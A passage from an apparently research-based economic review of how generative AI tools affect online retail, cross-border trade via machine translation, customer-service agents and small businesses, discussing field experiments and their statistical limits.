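Sellers who knew the business had already written titles for the Google advertisements. One seller's title for a pair of sunglasses began "2024 New Arrival". The AI version dropped those words and began with "Men's Polarized". It reads better, but Google Shopping displays the first few words of a title most prominently, and sellers fill them with terms that attract clicks. Advertisements with AI titles got 7.7% fewer views and 10.3% fewer clicks. Both declines are statistically clear, though the fall in sales is not. Fang and colleagues attribute the results to using a model that had not been trained on shopping advertisements. They also suggest that Google may have ranked the new titles lower or recognised them as AI-written, but they could not test either idea.

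This failure also shows a limit of the previous section's gap-filling formula, in which each seller uses the better of their own text and the tool's. Sellers in the advertising experiment could not choose, because the company replaced every product title in the treatment group, including the good ones. An operator that imposes a mediocre tool on everyone in this way can make its most skilled sellers worse off. For the product descriptions, the company added the AI text and kept the original.

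Percentages are also a poor guide to how much money each tool brings in. Per shopper, the chatbot added 27 cents in two months, search refinement 6.5 cents in nine days and the descriptions one cent in a week. Fang and colleagues scaled these amounts up to a year, included the push messages and arrived at a total of $4.63 to $5.18 per shopper. Search contributes the most, $2.63, because people search so often.

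The calculation is generous because it leaves out the ad titles and the cost of running the tools, and assumes that a typical shopper asks the chatbot a pre-purchase question every two months. The chatbot estimate is based only on shoppers who asked a question. If the typical shopper asks once a year, the chatbot's share falls from as much as $1.64 to 27 cents. The calculation also assumes that the tools' benefits add up. Columbia Business School says in its list of findings that the benefits "stack" across the shopping journey, but the study could not test this because almost nobody was in two experiments at once.

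### Obscure products

Fang and colleagues tested whether the tools spread sales to less popular products. They ranked the products in each category by units sold and defined tail products as the lowest-ranked ones that together made up half of sales. The last column below gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool helped tail products and other products equally.

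| Tool | Sales of tail products | Sales of best-sellers | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query refinement | +4.9% | −0.5% | 3% |
| Chatbot | +21.3% | +8.8% | 27% |
| Product descriptions | +2.0% | +2.1% | 96% |
| Push messages | +2.4% | −0.9% | 63% |
| Google ad titles | −9.4% | −1.7% | 34% |

Query refinement was the only tool that clearly favoured less popular products, which accounted for almost all of its sales gain. Best-sellers lost little or nothing. Sales rose by 6.5% in categories where the top 1% of products have a relatively small share of sales. In more concentrated categories they fell by 0.8%, a change indistinguishable from zero. A precise query makes more difference to what a shopper finds when a category has many different products and none dominates.

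The chatbot may also have helped obscure products. It raised the share of shoppers who bought one by 30%, compared with 10% for best-sellers. That difference is statistically significant, but the difference in the chatbot's effect on sales is not. Obscure products tend to have fewer reviews, so the chatbot's answer may be the only information a shopper can get.

The descriptions were an exception because, if anything, they brought in more additional buyers for best-sellers than for tail products. They raised sales of expensive items by 4.1% and of cheap ones by 0.9%, a difference that is only marginally significant. This may be because people read more carefully when more money is at stake.

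One reason for these mixed results is that the tools act at different moments. A refined query can show shoppers an unknown zip they would never have seen otherwise, which is better targeting in the sense of Huanxing Yang's model. Shoppers see a description only after clicking on the product, so a better description can persuade more visitors to buy but cannot bring in more visitors unless search engines also use the text.

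The other reason is that some of the differences could be due to chance. In each of five experiments, the researchers compared sales by product sales rank, category concentration and price, for a total of 15 comparisons. Three show differences that would arise by chance less than 10% of the time, but we would expect one or two even if the tools affected all products equally. The two results for search are more believable than the others because they are the strongest of the 15 and fit the theory.

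Other experiments with search tools also found that buyers explored more widely. NTU (2025), the Singapore university, describes a 30-day trial with over 58,000 consumers. The treatment group got AI suggestions for what to search for, meant partly to help people before they had typed much, while the control group had only the usual auto-completion. People with suggestions placed more orders, tried more new merchants and bought a wider variety of things. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Platform Information Provision and Consumer Search*, studied a tool on a large Chinese platform that responded to a general search such as "headphones" by suggesting more specific ones. It had no immediate effect on purchases, but over six months people ordered more, especially products that were not top sellers, a change that a nine-day experiment could miss.

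AI that chooses products may have the opposite effect from AI that helps people search. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz tested several shopping agents, programs that choose products for customers. According to EconoTimes' *Shopping agents often pick the same products, a16z study finds* (2026), at least one other agent picked the same product as a given agent 73% of the time. More specific requests changed some of the choices. These are an investor's own tests with no real purchases to compare, but the concern is reasonable. A search engine returns hundreds of products, and a shopper who scrolls may find an obscure one. An agent that returns two or three is unlikely to include one unless the customer asks for something unusual.

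### Information or persuasion

To check whether AI had led shoppers to make purchases they regretted, Fang and colleagues tracked returns for a year after purchase and looked at the share of ratings with four or five stars.

Return rates fell by 3.9% among buyers in the description experiment and by 11.4% in the push message experiment, and neither fall is likely to be due to chance. The changes in the chatbot and search refinement experiments were too small to detect. The share of good ratings rose by 4.5% with the chatbot, though only about 1,000 buyers left a rating. It did not change significantly in the other experiments.

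The fall in returns after push messages is suspiciously large. Only two-fifths of the treatment group got AI messages, so if the messages caused the whole decline, returns among the people who saw them must have dropped by more than a quarter. That seems like a large effect for the wording of a notification. The result for product descriptions is easier to believe, because a buyer who knows an item's size and material in advance has less reason to send it back.

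Average return rates can also hide regret among the buyers who matter most here, those who bought only because of the tool. In the description experiment, they made up roughly one in 80 of the treatment group's buyers. If they had returned their purchases twice as often as everyone else, the overall return rate would have risen by just 1.3%, too little for the experiment to detect. The improvement in returns therefore mainly reflects people who would have bought something anyway. The chatbot evidence is more informative because nearly one in five of the chatbot group's buyers bought only because of it. A doubled return rate among them would have raised the overall rate by about 18%, which is outside the range consistent with the data.

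Pushy selling would tend to raise cart value, the amount each buyer spends, by getting people to buy more things or more expensive ones. Average cart value did not change significantly in any of the experiments, but it rose by 4% to 5% among less active and lower-spending buyers in the search and description experiments. For search, persuasion probably had little to do with the rise, because the model rewrote queries in the background and added no sales talk. Those buyers may have found better and more expensive products. For descriptions, either explanation is possible.

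The strongest evidence that AI can increase sales by informing shoppers comes from a different platform. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistant in Online Shopping*, Wang, Huang and colleagues studied livestream sales, where a host presents products on video, and gave randomly chosen viewers access to an AI chat assistant. Nordqvist (2026), in *An AI shopping assistant increased sales in a livestream experiment*, reports that sales rose by 3% and the return rate fell by 12.55%. If the assistant had mostly persuaded people to make bad purchases, returns should have risen. The assistant also interrupted the show for some viewers, but on balance the benefit of the information outweighed the disturbance.

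Both companies had reason to keep customers satisfied, and neither study tested what happens when an operator uses AI to push particular products. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examines that danger with a controlled shopping task modelled on online retail. Its premise is that a chatbot makes advertising harder to distinguish from advice, since the same model answers the question, selects the products and describes them. Many people already struggle to spot advertisements in ordinary search results. A retailer that earns more from some products than from others could make the chatbot in Fang and colleagues' experiment promote those products without changing how it looks.

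Even an honest assistant can lead some people to worse choices, at least in theory. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model shoppers who give too much weight to price or quality, whichever stands out in a comparison. Suppose a shopper would choose an excellent coat over a poor one. An assistant correctly lists the two best options for this shopper, the excellent coat and a decent one. Next to the decent coat, the excellent one looks expensive for what it adds. The shopper switches, but the lost quality is worth more to them than the money saved. In the model, this can happen even when the excellent coat has become cheaper, and even though shoppers as a whole are better off. The mistake might not show up in return rates, because the buyer may be content with the decent coat.

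### After the models of 2023 and 2024

The language models behind these seven tools date from 2023 and the first half of 2024. Models have improved greatly since, so some results would probably be different today. A current model would be more likely to know that shopping advertisements need particular keywords, and Fang and colleagues consider the ad titles easy to improve. The platform evidently found AI worth expanding, since it used AI in more than 60 processes by 2025, and requests to its AI tools grew from about 50 million a day in mid-2024 to more than a billion a day in mid-2025.

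Better models won't necessarily produce larger gains in future experiments, though. Once a platform has a decent chatbot, the control group in its next experiment will have it too, so the experiment will measure only the improvement over that chatbot. The 16.3% gain came from going from no answer to an answer, which a company can do only once.

Shoppers' behaviour has changed as AI models have changed. Adobe, a software company that tracks visits to American retail sites, found that visitors arriving from AI tools were 42% more likely to buy than other visitors in March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Retail’s Best Customer Now Arrives From ChatGPT*. A year earlier they had been 38% less likely. These figures don't come from an experiment, so the tools may not have caused anyone to buy. People may now compare products in ChatGPT and visit a retailer's site only after they have decided.

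According to Guo and colleagues' summary, a large field experiment by Zheng, Zhu, Ye and Shen (*Management Science*, 2026) found that AI-enhanced search can increase purchases by turning what shoppers need into effective queries. This is close to the mechanism in the Polish, Arabic and Japanese experiment. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes trials of an AI sales agent called Javo on 100 websites in 14 industries. The trials compare Javo with no agent, with each site's own staff, and with a leading general-purpose model running in the same software. The last comparison shows how much of the effect comes from Javo's special training.

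Whether customers know that they are talking to a machine may matter as much as the machine's quality. *Selling in the Wild* cites a 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues in which chatbots sold as well as proficient human workers when customers did not know they were chatbots. Telling customers beforehand cut purchases by about 80%. Attitudes may have softened now that so many people use chatbots every day, but the result suggests that an equally good answer may not have the same effect when customers know it comes from a chatbot.

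Evidence on which shoppers benefit from the newer assistants is harder to get. In August, DuBois and Guzman (2026) registered a trial, *Pocket Expert or Placebo?*, that gives some people AI help with choices on a second-hand marketplace. They plan to compare people with more and less marketplace experience, but with about 100 participants, they could detect only a very large difference.

In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026), Yan, Zhong and colleagues analysed data on 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform. Older people, women and customers who already used the site heavily were the most likely to adopt its AI assistant, Wendao. The study is descriptive and does not show whether the assistant helped them, but it suggests that AI may not always help newcomers most. Newer and less active shoppers gained more at the retailer, but they received refined queries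 and AI descriptions without any effort. An assistant that shoppers must choose to open may mostly reach people who already know the site well.

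## Language barriers and customer conversations

Machine translation on a shopping site reaches everyone who browses in the language, including people who would never open an AI assistant. The first large measurement of its effect on trade comes from eBay. Spanish-speaking Latin America has no local eBay sites, so shoppers there use the American one. Until 2014, Microsoft's Bing Translator translated their search queries and the listing titles they saw. eBay replaced it with its own system, eBay Machine Translation, for queries in May 2014 and for titles in July.

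The new system was only moderately better. eBay showed three linguists both systems' translations of the 500 most frequent queries and counted a translation as acceptable if at least two of them approved it. By this measure, 84.4% of Bing's translations were acceptable, compared with 91.4% of the new system's. For example, Bing translated *celulares* as "cellular", while the new system translated it as "cell phones". MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* reports that the acceptable share for titles rose from 82% to 90%.

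### Two estimates of one change

*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2018) measures the effect with a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in US exports to countries that got the new system with the change in exports to countries that did not. Suppose American sellers shipped 100 parcels to Mexico before the switch and 130 after it, while shipments to a country without the system went from 100 to 110. Shipments to Mexico would presumably have reached 110 anyway, so the translator's effect is the increase from 110 to 130, or 18%. The method assumes that exports to the two groups of countries would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they had in the year before.

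By this comparison, the number of items exported through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5% within six months, while revenue rose by only 13.1%. Average prices fell slightly, possibly because more American sellers were competing for the same buyers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that buyers gained more than sellers. The fall in prices is an equilibrium effect, which the retailer's short experiments could not have picked up.

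Nobody assigned the countries at random, so the researchers had to rule out other explanations. If eBay had advertised more heavily in Latin America, more new buyers should have signed up, but that did not happen. Sellers might also have shipped goods to Mexico that would otherwise have gone to China, which would shrink exports to the control group and inflate the estimate. The researchers largely avoided that problem by comparing eBay's exports with all US exports to the same Latin American countries, of which eBay's are a tiny part. They found a similar rise in revenue, 11.8%. In a VoxEU column, they also report similar effects when looking only at the two weeks on either side of the switch.

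When Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu published the study in *Management Science* as *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), the headline figure became 10.9%, because the main comparison was now between longer and shorter titles instead of between countries. There is more to translate in a fifteen-word title than in a five-word one, whereas an advertising campaign would presumably help both listings equally. After title translation began, exports rose by an extra 1.06% for each additional word in the title, or 10.9% for a title of about ten words. This figure covers only the translation of titles, while the 17.5%, which the appendix keeps as a supporting result, covers queries and titles together. Comparing titles guards better against other events in Latin America that year, but it misses any benefit that long and short titles share.

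Both figures look large for an improvement of 7 or 8 percentage points in translation quality. One reason may be that a sale needs several translations to work in a row, and small improvements at successive steps multiply. If a sale requires acceptable translations of both the query and the title, Bing delivered both 69% of the time (0.844 × 0.82) and eBay's system 82% (0.914 × 0.90), an increase of 19%. For titles alone, the increase is 10%. These increases closely match the two estimates, but this is partly luck, since shoppers can retype a failed query and guess at a garbled title.

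### Inexperienced buyers and long titles

The working paper counts buyers as experienced if they had spent at least $2,500 on eBay in the previous year. Purchases by everyone else rose by 17.6%, compared with about 11.5% for experienced buyers. Experienced buyers may have needed the new system less because they knew more English or already used another translation tool.

These are relative gains. A buyer who spends $3,000 a year and buys 11.5% more adds $345, while one who spends $300 and buys 17.6% more adds $53. The gap between the two groups in dollars per buyer probably widened.

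The new system also helped most where buyers depend on a listing's text. Exports of varied goods such as clothes and antiques rose by 18.7%, and those of standardised goods such as phones and books by 12.5%. Exports mostly grew by 6 to 10 percentage points less for listings with titles of 12 words or fewer than for those with titles of 20 or more. Exports of items under $10 rose by 19.3%, compared with about 13.5% for items over $50, probably because few people will work out what a foreign title means to buy something cheap. The newcomer in the earlier search example likewise gave up when looking wasn't worth the effort.

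In their VoxEU column, the researchers write that language barriers hinder trade, especially among small enterprises. This is plausible because small sellers often deal in unusual goods, but the researchers made comparisons by type of product and buyer, not by seller size.

In 2014, eBay's system translated phrase by phrase, using statistics about which English phrase usually corresponds to which Spanish one. Neural networks, which take the whole sentence into account, have since replaced that approach. Language models can also infer what a shopper meant, as the retailer's model did with queries in Arabic, Japanese and Polish. Spanish-speaking shoppers now start with much better translations than they did in 2014, so eBay's figures are a poor guide to what the next improvement would add.

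### Translating a conversation

A complaint is harder to translate than a title, because each side has to understand the last message before writing the next. The retailer that Fang and colleagues studied handles many complaints through agents in the Philippines who write in English. Hiring native speakers for each market would cost about three times as much.

In October 2023, the company ran a test with about 200,000 non-English-speaking customers who had contacted it, for instance about a promotion or a dispute with a seller. It randomly assigned two-thirds of them to a Filipino agent with AI translation in both directions and the rest to a Filipino agent without it. Customer satisfaction was 5.2% higher with translation.

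The company released no significance test for this figure, but with so many customers, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the figure is the share of customers who were satisfied, chance would rarely produce a difference that large even if only one in ten left a rating. It is less clear what satisfaction measures, since a customer may be relieved to read Polish and still not get a refund. The test also compared translation with untranslated English, so it does not show whether an agent using translation is as good as a native speaker.

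The improvement is modest given that the control group had to settle disputes in a language they did not speak. Some of them may have copied the agent's messages into a free translation tool, in which case the company's tool mainly made translation more convenient rather than newly possible.

### How advice travels from the best agents to the newest

Filipino agents also made up most of the workforce in a well-known study of AI in customer service, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). The study used data on 5,172 agents who answered small American businesses' technical questions about software. A chat took about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

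The tool they received was built on GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The tool's developer trained the model further on past chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long that took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Top agents often ask more questions before they propose a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. They may not be able to describe all such habits, but a model can learn them from thousands of examples. During a live chat, the tool showed the agent suggested replies and links to technical documents. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

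Most of the rollout took place in the autumn and winter of 2020–21. Agents got the tool at different times, partly because only two people ran the three-hour training sessions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used these differences in timing to make a comparison like the one at eBay, but between agents rather than countries. They compared how an agent's results changed after the agent got the tool with how results changed over the same months among agents who did not have it.

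Managers chose which agents went first, and those agents were already somewhat better than the rest. Comparing each agent with their own earlier results deals with much of that problem. The firm had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents. Its results point to similar effects, although the researchers could not identify the pilot's control group.

On average, agents solved 15% more problems per hour with the tool. The increase was 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents, while the most skilled and experienced gained little. Agents with two months' experience who had the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it.

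The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly, a loss the gap-filling formula does not allow for. These agents followed the suggestions more and more over time, even though doing so lowered the quality of their conversations. The researchers point out a risk over the long term that if the best agents contribute fewer ideas of their own, later versions of the tool will have less to learn from when new problems appear.

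Agents retained some of the software's advice. When it failed unexpectedly, those who had used it still solved problems faster than before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. This is evidence that novices keep learning when a tool does part of the job, at least if the tool shows them good answers and lets them decide whether to use them.

Agents' written English also became more fluent, particularly among those outside the United States. Customers therefore read better English, but the agents had not necessarily learned to write it, because they could send suggestions unchanged. Agents may still have benefited, since customers became more polite and asked to speak to a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. Clearer English could explain part of that change, but so could faster solutions.

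Managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets such as chats per hour made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay. Newcomers who improve quickly can therefore earn more. Top agents supplied the examples the tool learned from, but the bonuses the researchers describe rewarded them only for their own chats. The study has no data on individual pay, so it cannot show how agents and the firm split the gain.

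GPT-3 is now six years old, and current models are far more capable. A tool based on a current model might help the best agents as well, because it would no longer be limited to what those agents already do. It might also solve enough problems by itself for the firm to need fewer agents.

### A randomised test at Alibaba

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-week experiment in early 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main Chinese shopping site. A random half of the 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job, got an AI assistant that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. These agents identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.04 points on a scale of one to five.

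The assistant also made communication easier for customers, who wrote shorter messages and sent fewer pictures when agents used it. But it did not solve more of their problems. In 38% of chats, the customer came back about the same issue within three days, and the assistant made no detectable difference to that rate. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer had not changed, so an agent who could not approve a refund before the experiment still could not approve one. Translation may also have made the retailer's chats easier without solving more problems, but satisfaction is the only outcome available for those chats.

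Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. Access to the assistant raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points in the lowest fifth of agents and lowered them by 0.28 points in the highest fifth, where slightly more customers also came back with the same problem. They suggest that the assistant disrupted the best agents' way of working. Taobao agents handle several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent more time in other chats before returning to the first customer, although this result is only marginally significant.

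However, the differences between agents look too large. The average rating of the lowest fifth of agents with the assistant rose from 2.18 to 2.98, an increase of 0.80 that is almost identical to the estimated effect. Some agents get poor ratings in a given month because they are unlucky with their customers, and they usually do better the next month with or without a new tool. Similar agents without the assistant should therefore have improved too, which would leave an effect well below 0.80. This tendency, called *regression to the mean*, would also pull down the ratings of the top fifth.

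The gap probably still narrows somewhat. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found larger gains for agents who were new to the job, and luck in one month cannot affect how long someone has worked there. At Alibaba, the weakest agents also used the assistant in 39% of their chats, compared with 18% for the best.

### Languages with worse tools

These studies cover languages with plenty of text for software to learn from. Speakers of smaller languages face some of the highest barriers on an international site, so they have a lot to gain. But they also tend to get the worst tools, because models learn from existing text and far less of it is available in Amharic, for example, than in English.

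eBay's other launches in 2014 offer a small test. In France, Italy and Spain, the share of acceptable translations rose by an average of 5.6 percentage points, and exports from Britain and Ireland rose by 0.8% for each word in a listing's title. In Latin America, both the improvement in titles (8 points) and the effect per word (1.06%) were larger. Trade thus grew more where translation improved more, as one would expect, but two regions are too few to establish a pattern.

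The system's translation from English to Russian started with the lowest score on BLEU, an automatic measure that compares a machine's translation with a human one. It rose from 14 to 24, while French rose only from 45 to 48. Yet exports to Russia rose by just 0.5% per word. This could mean that greatly improving a poor translator achieves little, but *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* cautions that BLEU scores are not comparable between languages, and that Russia's annexation of Crimea brought sanctions soon after the launch.

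The earlier point about successive steps helps explain how both forces could operate. Suppose a purchase happens only if four translations all work: the query, the title, the description and the seller's answer to a question. The figures below are invented, except for 82% and 90%, which are eBay's figures for Spanish titles.

| Language and stage | Each translation works | All four work |
|---|---|---|
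| Well served, before an upgrade | 82% | 45% |
| Well served, after it | 90% | 66% |
| Poorly served, before an upgrade | 40% | 3% |
| Poorly served, after it | 60% | 13% |
| Poorly served, after a second upgrade | 80% | 41% |

The first upgrade improves each translation by 20 points in the poorly served language and by only 8 in the well-served one. Even so, about 10 more attempts in 100 succeed in the poorly served language, compared with 20 in the well-served one. The poorly served language has a much larger relative gain, with its success rate rising about fivefold, because it started near zero. After the second upgrade, another 28 attempts in 100 succeed, more than the well-served language gained from its upgrade. Speakers of poorly served languages could therefore gain the least in absolute terms while their tools are bad and the most once the tools become reasonably good.

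The customer-support study found a similar pattern for topics. AI helped most with moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom met but which appeared often enough in the training data. Agents needed less help with common problems, and the tool sometimes had too little data to suggest anything for the rarest ones. If the same is true of languages, the largest gains may go to speakers of moderately well-served languages.

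The benefit also depends on how well a person already knows the second language. The researchers from non-English-speaking countries who gained from AI in Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch's study could probably read English well, even if they wrote it slowly. A Polish psychologist or a Filipino support agent can notice when AI has changed the meaning of a sentence, but a Polish shopper who knows no English can't tell that a translated title is wrong. The gains for researchers and support agents may therefore overstate what people with no English would get from an equally good tool.

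### Who loses when the barrier falls

Some people earn their living from language barriers. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a British survey by the Society of Authors, with 787 respondents, in which 36% of translators reported losing work because of AI. People who have lost work have more reason to answer such a survey, and the figure does not measure how much each of them lost. The paper also refers to collections of translators' accounts, in which some say they left the profession because they could no longer make a living from it.

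Translators can also lose income while keeping their clients. According to *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* (2026), clients increasingly use raw machine translation for routine texts. When they still want a person involved, they often ask for *post-editing*, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. They expect this to be cheaper and faster than human translation, but of the same quality.

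AI supplies the knowledge of a language that clients lack and used to buy from translators. Legal translators may keep more of their income than translators of routine texts, because a mistake in a contract can be expensive and somebody has to be able to recognise it. *AI Literacy for Legal Translation* argues that growing use of AI makes informed human judgement more important in legal translation. If that is right, the income gap between the two groups will probably widen, although both may earn less.

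*Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) adds that translators are treated unfairly, because their published work, choices of terms and corrections to machine drafts helped train the systems that now reduce the value of their work. The paper acknowledges that translations were only part of the training data, so it would be hard to calculate what any translator is owed. Top customer-support agents also taught a machine to do part of their job, but they were employees and still received a wage, whereas a freelance translator whose client switches to AI is paid less or not at all.

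Sellers can lose too. Some of the American goods that Latin Americans bought on eBay after 2014 may have replaced purchases from local shops. The eBay study measured US exports but not those shops' sales, so it shows how much American sellers gained but not whether local shops lost business.

In customer service, AI translation reduces what employers will pay for workers who speak a particular language. Once an English-speaking agent in Manila can serve a customer in Warsaw, a retailer has less reason to hire a Polish speaker at three times the cost. The agent in Manila gains only while the retailer needs a person to answer, and its chatbot could already reply to shoppers in every language.

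Leigh (2026) warns in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that cheap machine expertise threatens countries that export such services, such as India and the Philippines. AI may therefore narrow the gap between new and experienced agents in Manila while reducing the number of jobs there. The customer-support study cannot show whether this happened even at the one firm it covered, because it has no data on wages or the firm's overall demand for workers.

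## AI tools and advice for small businesses

The owner of a small shop may photograph the stock, set the prices, answer customers and pack the parcels. Doing one of these jobs faster does not necessarily make the business grow, so Barwick and colleagues tracked each firm's total sales. They studied a leading Chinese e-commerce platform that in 2024 added generative AI to the software its sellers already used to run their shops.

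Barwick and colleagues argue that large firms have gained most from AI so far because using it well took investments in models, data and reorganised work. This platform's operator made most of those investments for everyone. In April 2024 it released tools that create and edit product pictures, videos and titles. In July it added tools that produce daily performance reports, compare a shop with its competitors, suggest products and suppliers, and help with promotions, customer service and deliveries. The first month was free, then sellers paid RMB 99 (about $14) a month.

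### What happened to adopters' sales

Researchers often infer which firms use AI from job advertisements or patents. This works badly for small firms, because a shop with five employees that uses AI to write its listings doesn't advertise AI jobs or file patents. Barwick and colleagues could instead see every seller's AI requests, along with its monthly operations and sales from October 2023 to July 2025.

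The study focused on firms with annual sales below RMB 5 million (about $700,000). Like the eBay translation study, it used a difference-in-differences comparison, but it also matched adopters with similar firms that had not adopted the tools. If a shop selling RMB 20,000 of kitchenware a month adopted the tools, for instance, its match would be a similar shop that did not.

Adopters' monthly sales rose by 51.6% relative to their matches. The number of orders rose by 47.0%, so the average order was only about 3% larger. Adopters also reached more customers, introduced new products faster and improved the quality of their products and service.

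The smallest firms had the largest percentage gains, though not necessarily the largest gains in money. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Shared AI tools were linked to higher sales for small online sellers* that sales are not profit, since extra orders also bring costs for advertising, delivery and returns. The RMB 99 fee is a minor obstacle. If a shop's sales rise by 51.6% and it keeps 10% of the extra sales as profit, it recovers the fee as long as it sold more than about RMB 1,900 a month before adoption. Only a tiny shop sells less than that, but a larger one could also lose money if its sales grew much less than average.

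### Cheaper routine work and better information

One explanation Barwick and colleagues offer for the growth is that AI makes routine work cheaper. Writing a listing takes about as long for a product that sells five times a month as for one that sells 500 times, so shops with few orders spend more time on listings per sale. Firms that adopted AI produced more product content and changed their listings more often, and the gains were largest for firms whose costs had been highest relative to their sales.

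Adopters also spent less staff time per order, but this is weaker evidence that AI saves work than it seems. If orders rise by 47% and staff work the same hours, time per order falls by about a third even if AI saves no work.

The second explanation is that both buyers and sellers had better information. Adopters posted more detailed product descriptions, which help buyers judge whether an item suits them, and sellers got information drawn from the whole platform. The gains were largest, especially for small firms, in markets where demand was hard to predict and buyers were poorly matched with products.

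Shared information can help a small seller more than a large one, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the typical error of a sales forecast, as a fraction of sales, is one divided by the square root of the number of past orders it uses. A shop with 10 past orders then has an error of about 32%, and one with 1,000 has an error of about 3.2%. If the platform gives each shop as much information as 100 more orders would provide, the small shop's error falls to 9.5% and the large shop's to 3.0%.

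A large shop might still earn more from its small improvement, because it has the cash to buy stock in time or a manager who knows which suggestions to follow. The model that Barwick and colleagues use to guide their analysis includes both gap-filling and complementarity. Every firm gets the same tools, which partly duplicate what capable firms already have. But if the value a firm gets from them rises steeply enough with its capability, larger firms gain more even in percentage terms. The model therefore doesn't predict which size of firm will gain most, so this has to be measured for each tool.

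### Firms that were about to grow anyway

The main objection to the 51.6% estimate is that sellers chose whether and when to adopt the AI tools. Matching pairs shops with similar pasts, but it can't ensure that their plans are similar. For example, a shop that has just found a good supplier may buy the tools to write 200 new listings. Its sales then rise mostly because of the supplier, while sales at the matched shop, which has no new supplier, stay the same.

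*How Marketplace Sellers Are Using AI*, a 2026 Marketplace Pulse survey, covered sellers with over $2 billion in combined annual revenue. About 16% of those with growing revenue reported no measurable result from AI, compared with roughly twice that share of those whose revenue was flat or falling. It is hard to tell whether AI helped the first group grow or whether growing businesses had more time and money to make use of it.

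An *instrumental variable*, which changes whether firms adopt but has no other influence on their sales, can help separate the two. Suppose a platform sends an extra reminder about its AI tools to a random half of its sellers. In that half, 30% adopt the tools, compared with 20% in the other half, and average sales are 3% higher. Sellers with plans to expand are equally common in both halves, so their plans can't explain the difference. If the reminder affects sales only through adoption, the 3% difference comes entirely from the extra 10% of sellers who adopted, so adoption raised their sales by about 30%.

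Researchers can rarely use a random reminder as their instrument, so they usually have to argue that the instrument affects the outcome only through the firm's decision. The result also applies only to firms whose decision the instrument changed. Barwick and colleagues report that their instrumental-variable estimates confirm the main results, which is the most direct answer to the objection.

The pattern of gains also provides some evidence that the tools contributed to the growth. Sales grew most where routine work had been most expensive and demand hardest to predict, which would be odd if the growth came only from sellers' plans. The larger gains among the smallest firms are weaker evidence. One successful product can double the sales of a shop with ten orders a month but hardly affects a shop with a thousand. If sellers tend to adopt the tools when they expect to grow, the results will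 therefore overstate the tools' effect most, in percentage terms, among the smallest shops.

The cross-border retailer's randomised experiments provide a rough check on the size of the effect. Lu Fang and Zhe Yuan, two of the five researchers, also worked on those experiments, which were released in an earlier version as *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Multiplying the effects of the chatbot, search refinement, product descriptions and push messages gives a sales increase of about 24%, and even that figure assumes every shopper asks the chatbot a question.

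The two settings differ in ways that could explain some of the gap. The retailer's experiments held prices and other inputs constant, whereas the Chinese sellers could add products, change their listings and run promotions for more than a year. Some of their extra sales may also have come from rivals. Still, the 51.6% estimate is more than twice the generous total from the experiments. The tools probably did raise sales, but the true effect may well be smaller.

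### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in Kenya. A team from American universities gave small business owners an AI assistant that offered advice, and left the owners to carry it out. The researchers decided at random who got access, which avoided the bias that arises when firms choose for themselves whether to adopt AI.

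The researchers recruited 640 business owners through Facebook advertisements. The typical owner was 26 years old, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. The businesses ranged from poultry farms to internet cafés, and most made a monthly profit of about $15 to $340. A random half of the owners got free access to a GPT-4-based assistant on WhatsApp, and the other half got guides written for small businesses in developing countries. Both groups received regular reminders, so any difference between them should come from the AI and not from being offered help.

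The researchers had adapted the assistant to its users. If an owner asked how to raise money, GPT-4 might suggest venture capital, but the assistant would more likely suggest asking relatives or forming a *chama*, an informal savings group. It answered most questions with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to learn more about one.

Access to the AI assistant made no detectable difference to average profit. In the months after the owners got it, monthly profit averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings in the AI group and 25,699 in the control group, a difference of about 1%. Profits had varied by nearly the same amount in both groups before, but afterward they varied more in the AI group.

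The researchers had announced in advance that they would compare owners whose businesses performed above the median before the experiment with owners whose businesses performed below it. According to the version published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant left low performers nearly 10% worse off, while high performers may have gained more than 15%. After Otis and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons, the loss among low performers and the difference between the groups remained statistically significant, but the gain among high performers was only marginally significant, so the evidence for it is weaker.

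Regression to the mean probably inflated the differences between Alibaba's agents, but it does not bias this comparison, because struggling businesses in the control group would have recovered just as much.

### Similar advice, different choices

Otis and colleagues compared the two groups of owners and found that they used the assistant at similar rates and asked about similar things. Among low performers, 88% asked it at least one question, compared with 84% of high performers. A program trained to predict from an owner's messages whether the business was a high or low performer was right 49% of the time, no better than chance. A program trained on the assistant's answers was no more accurate.

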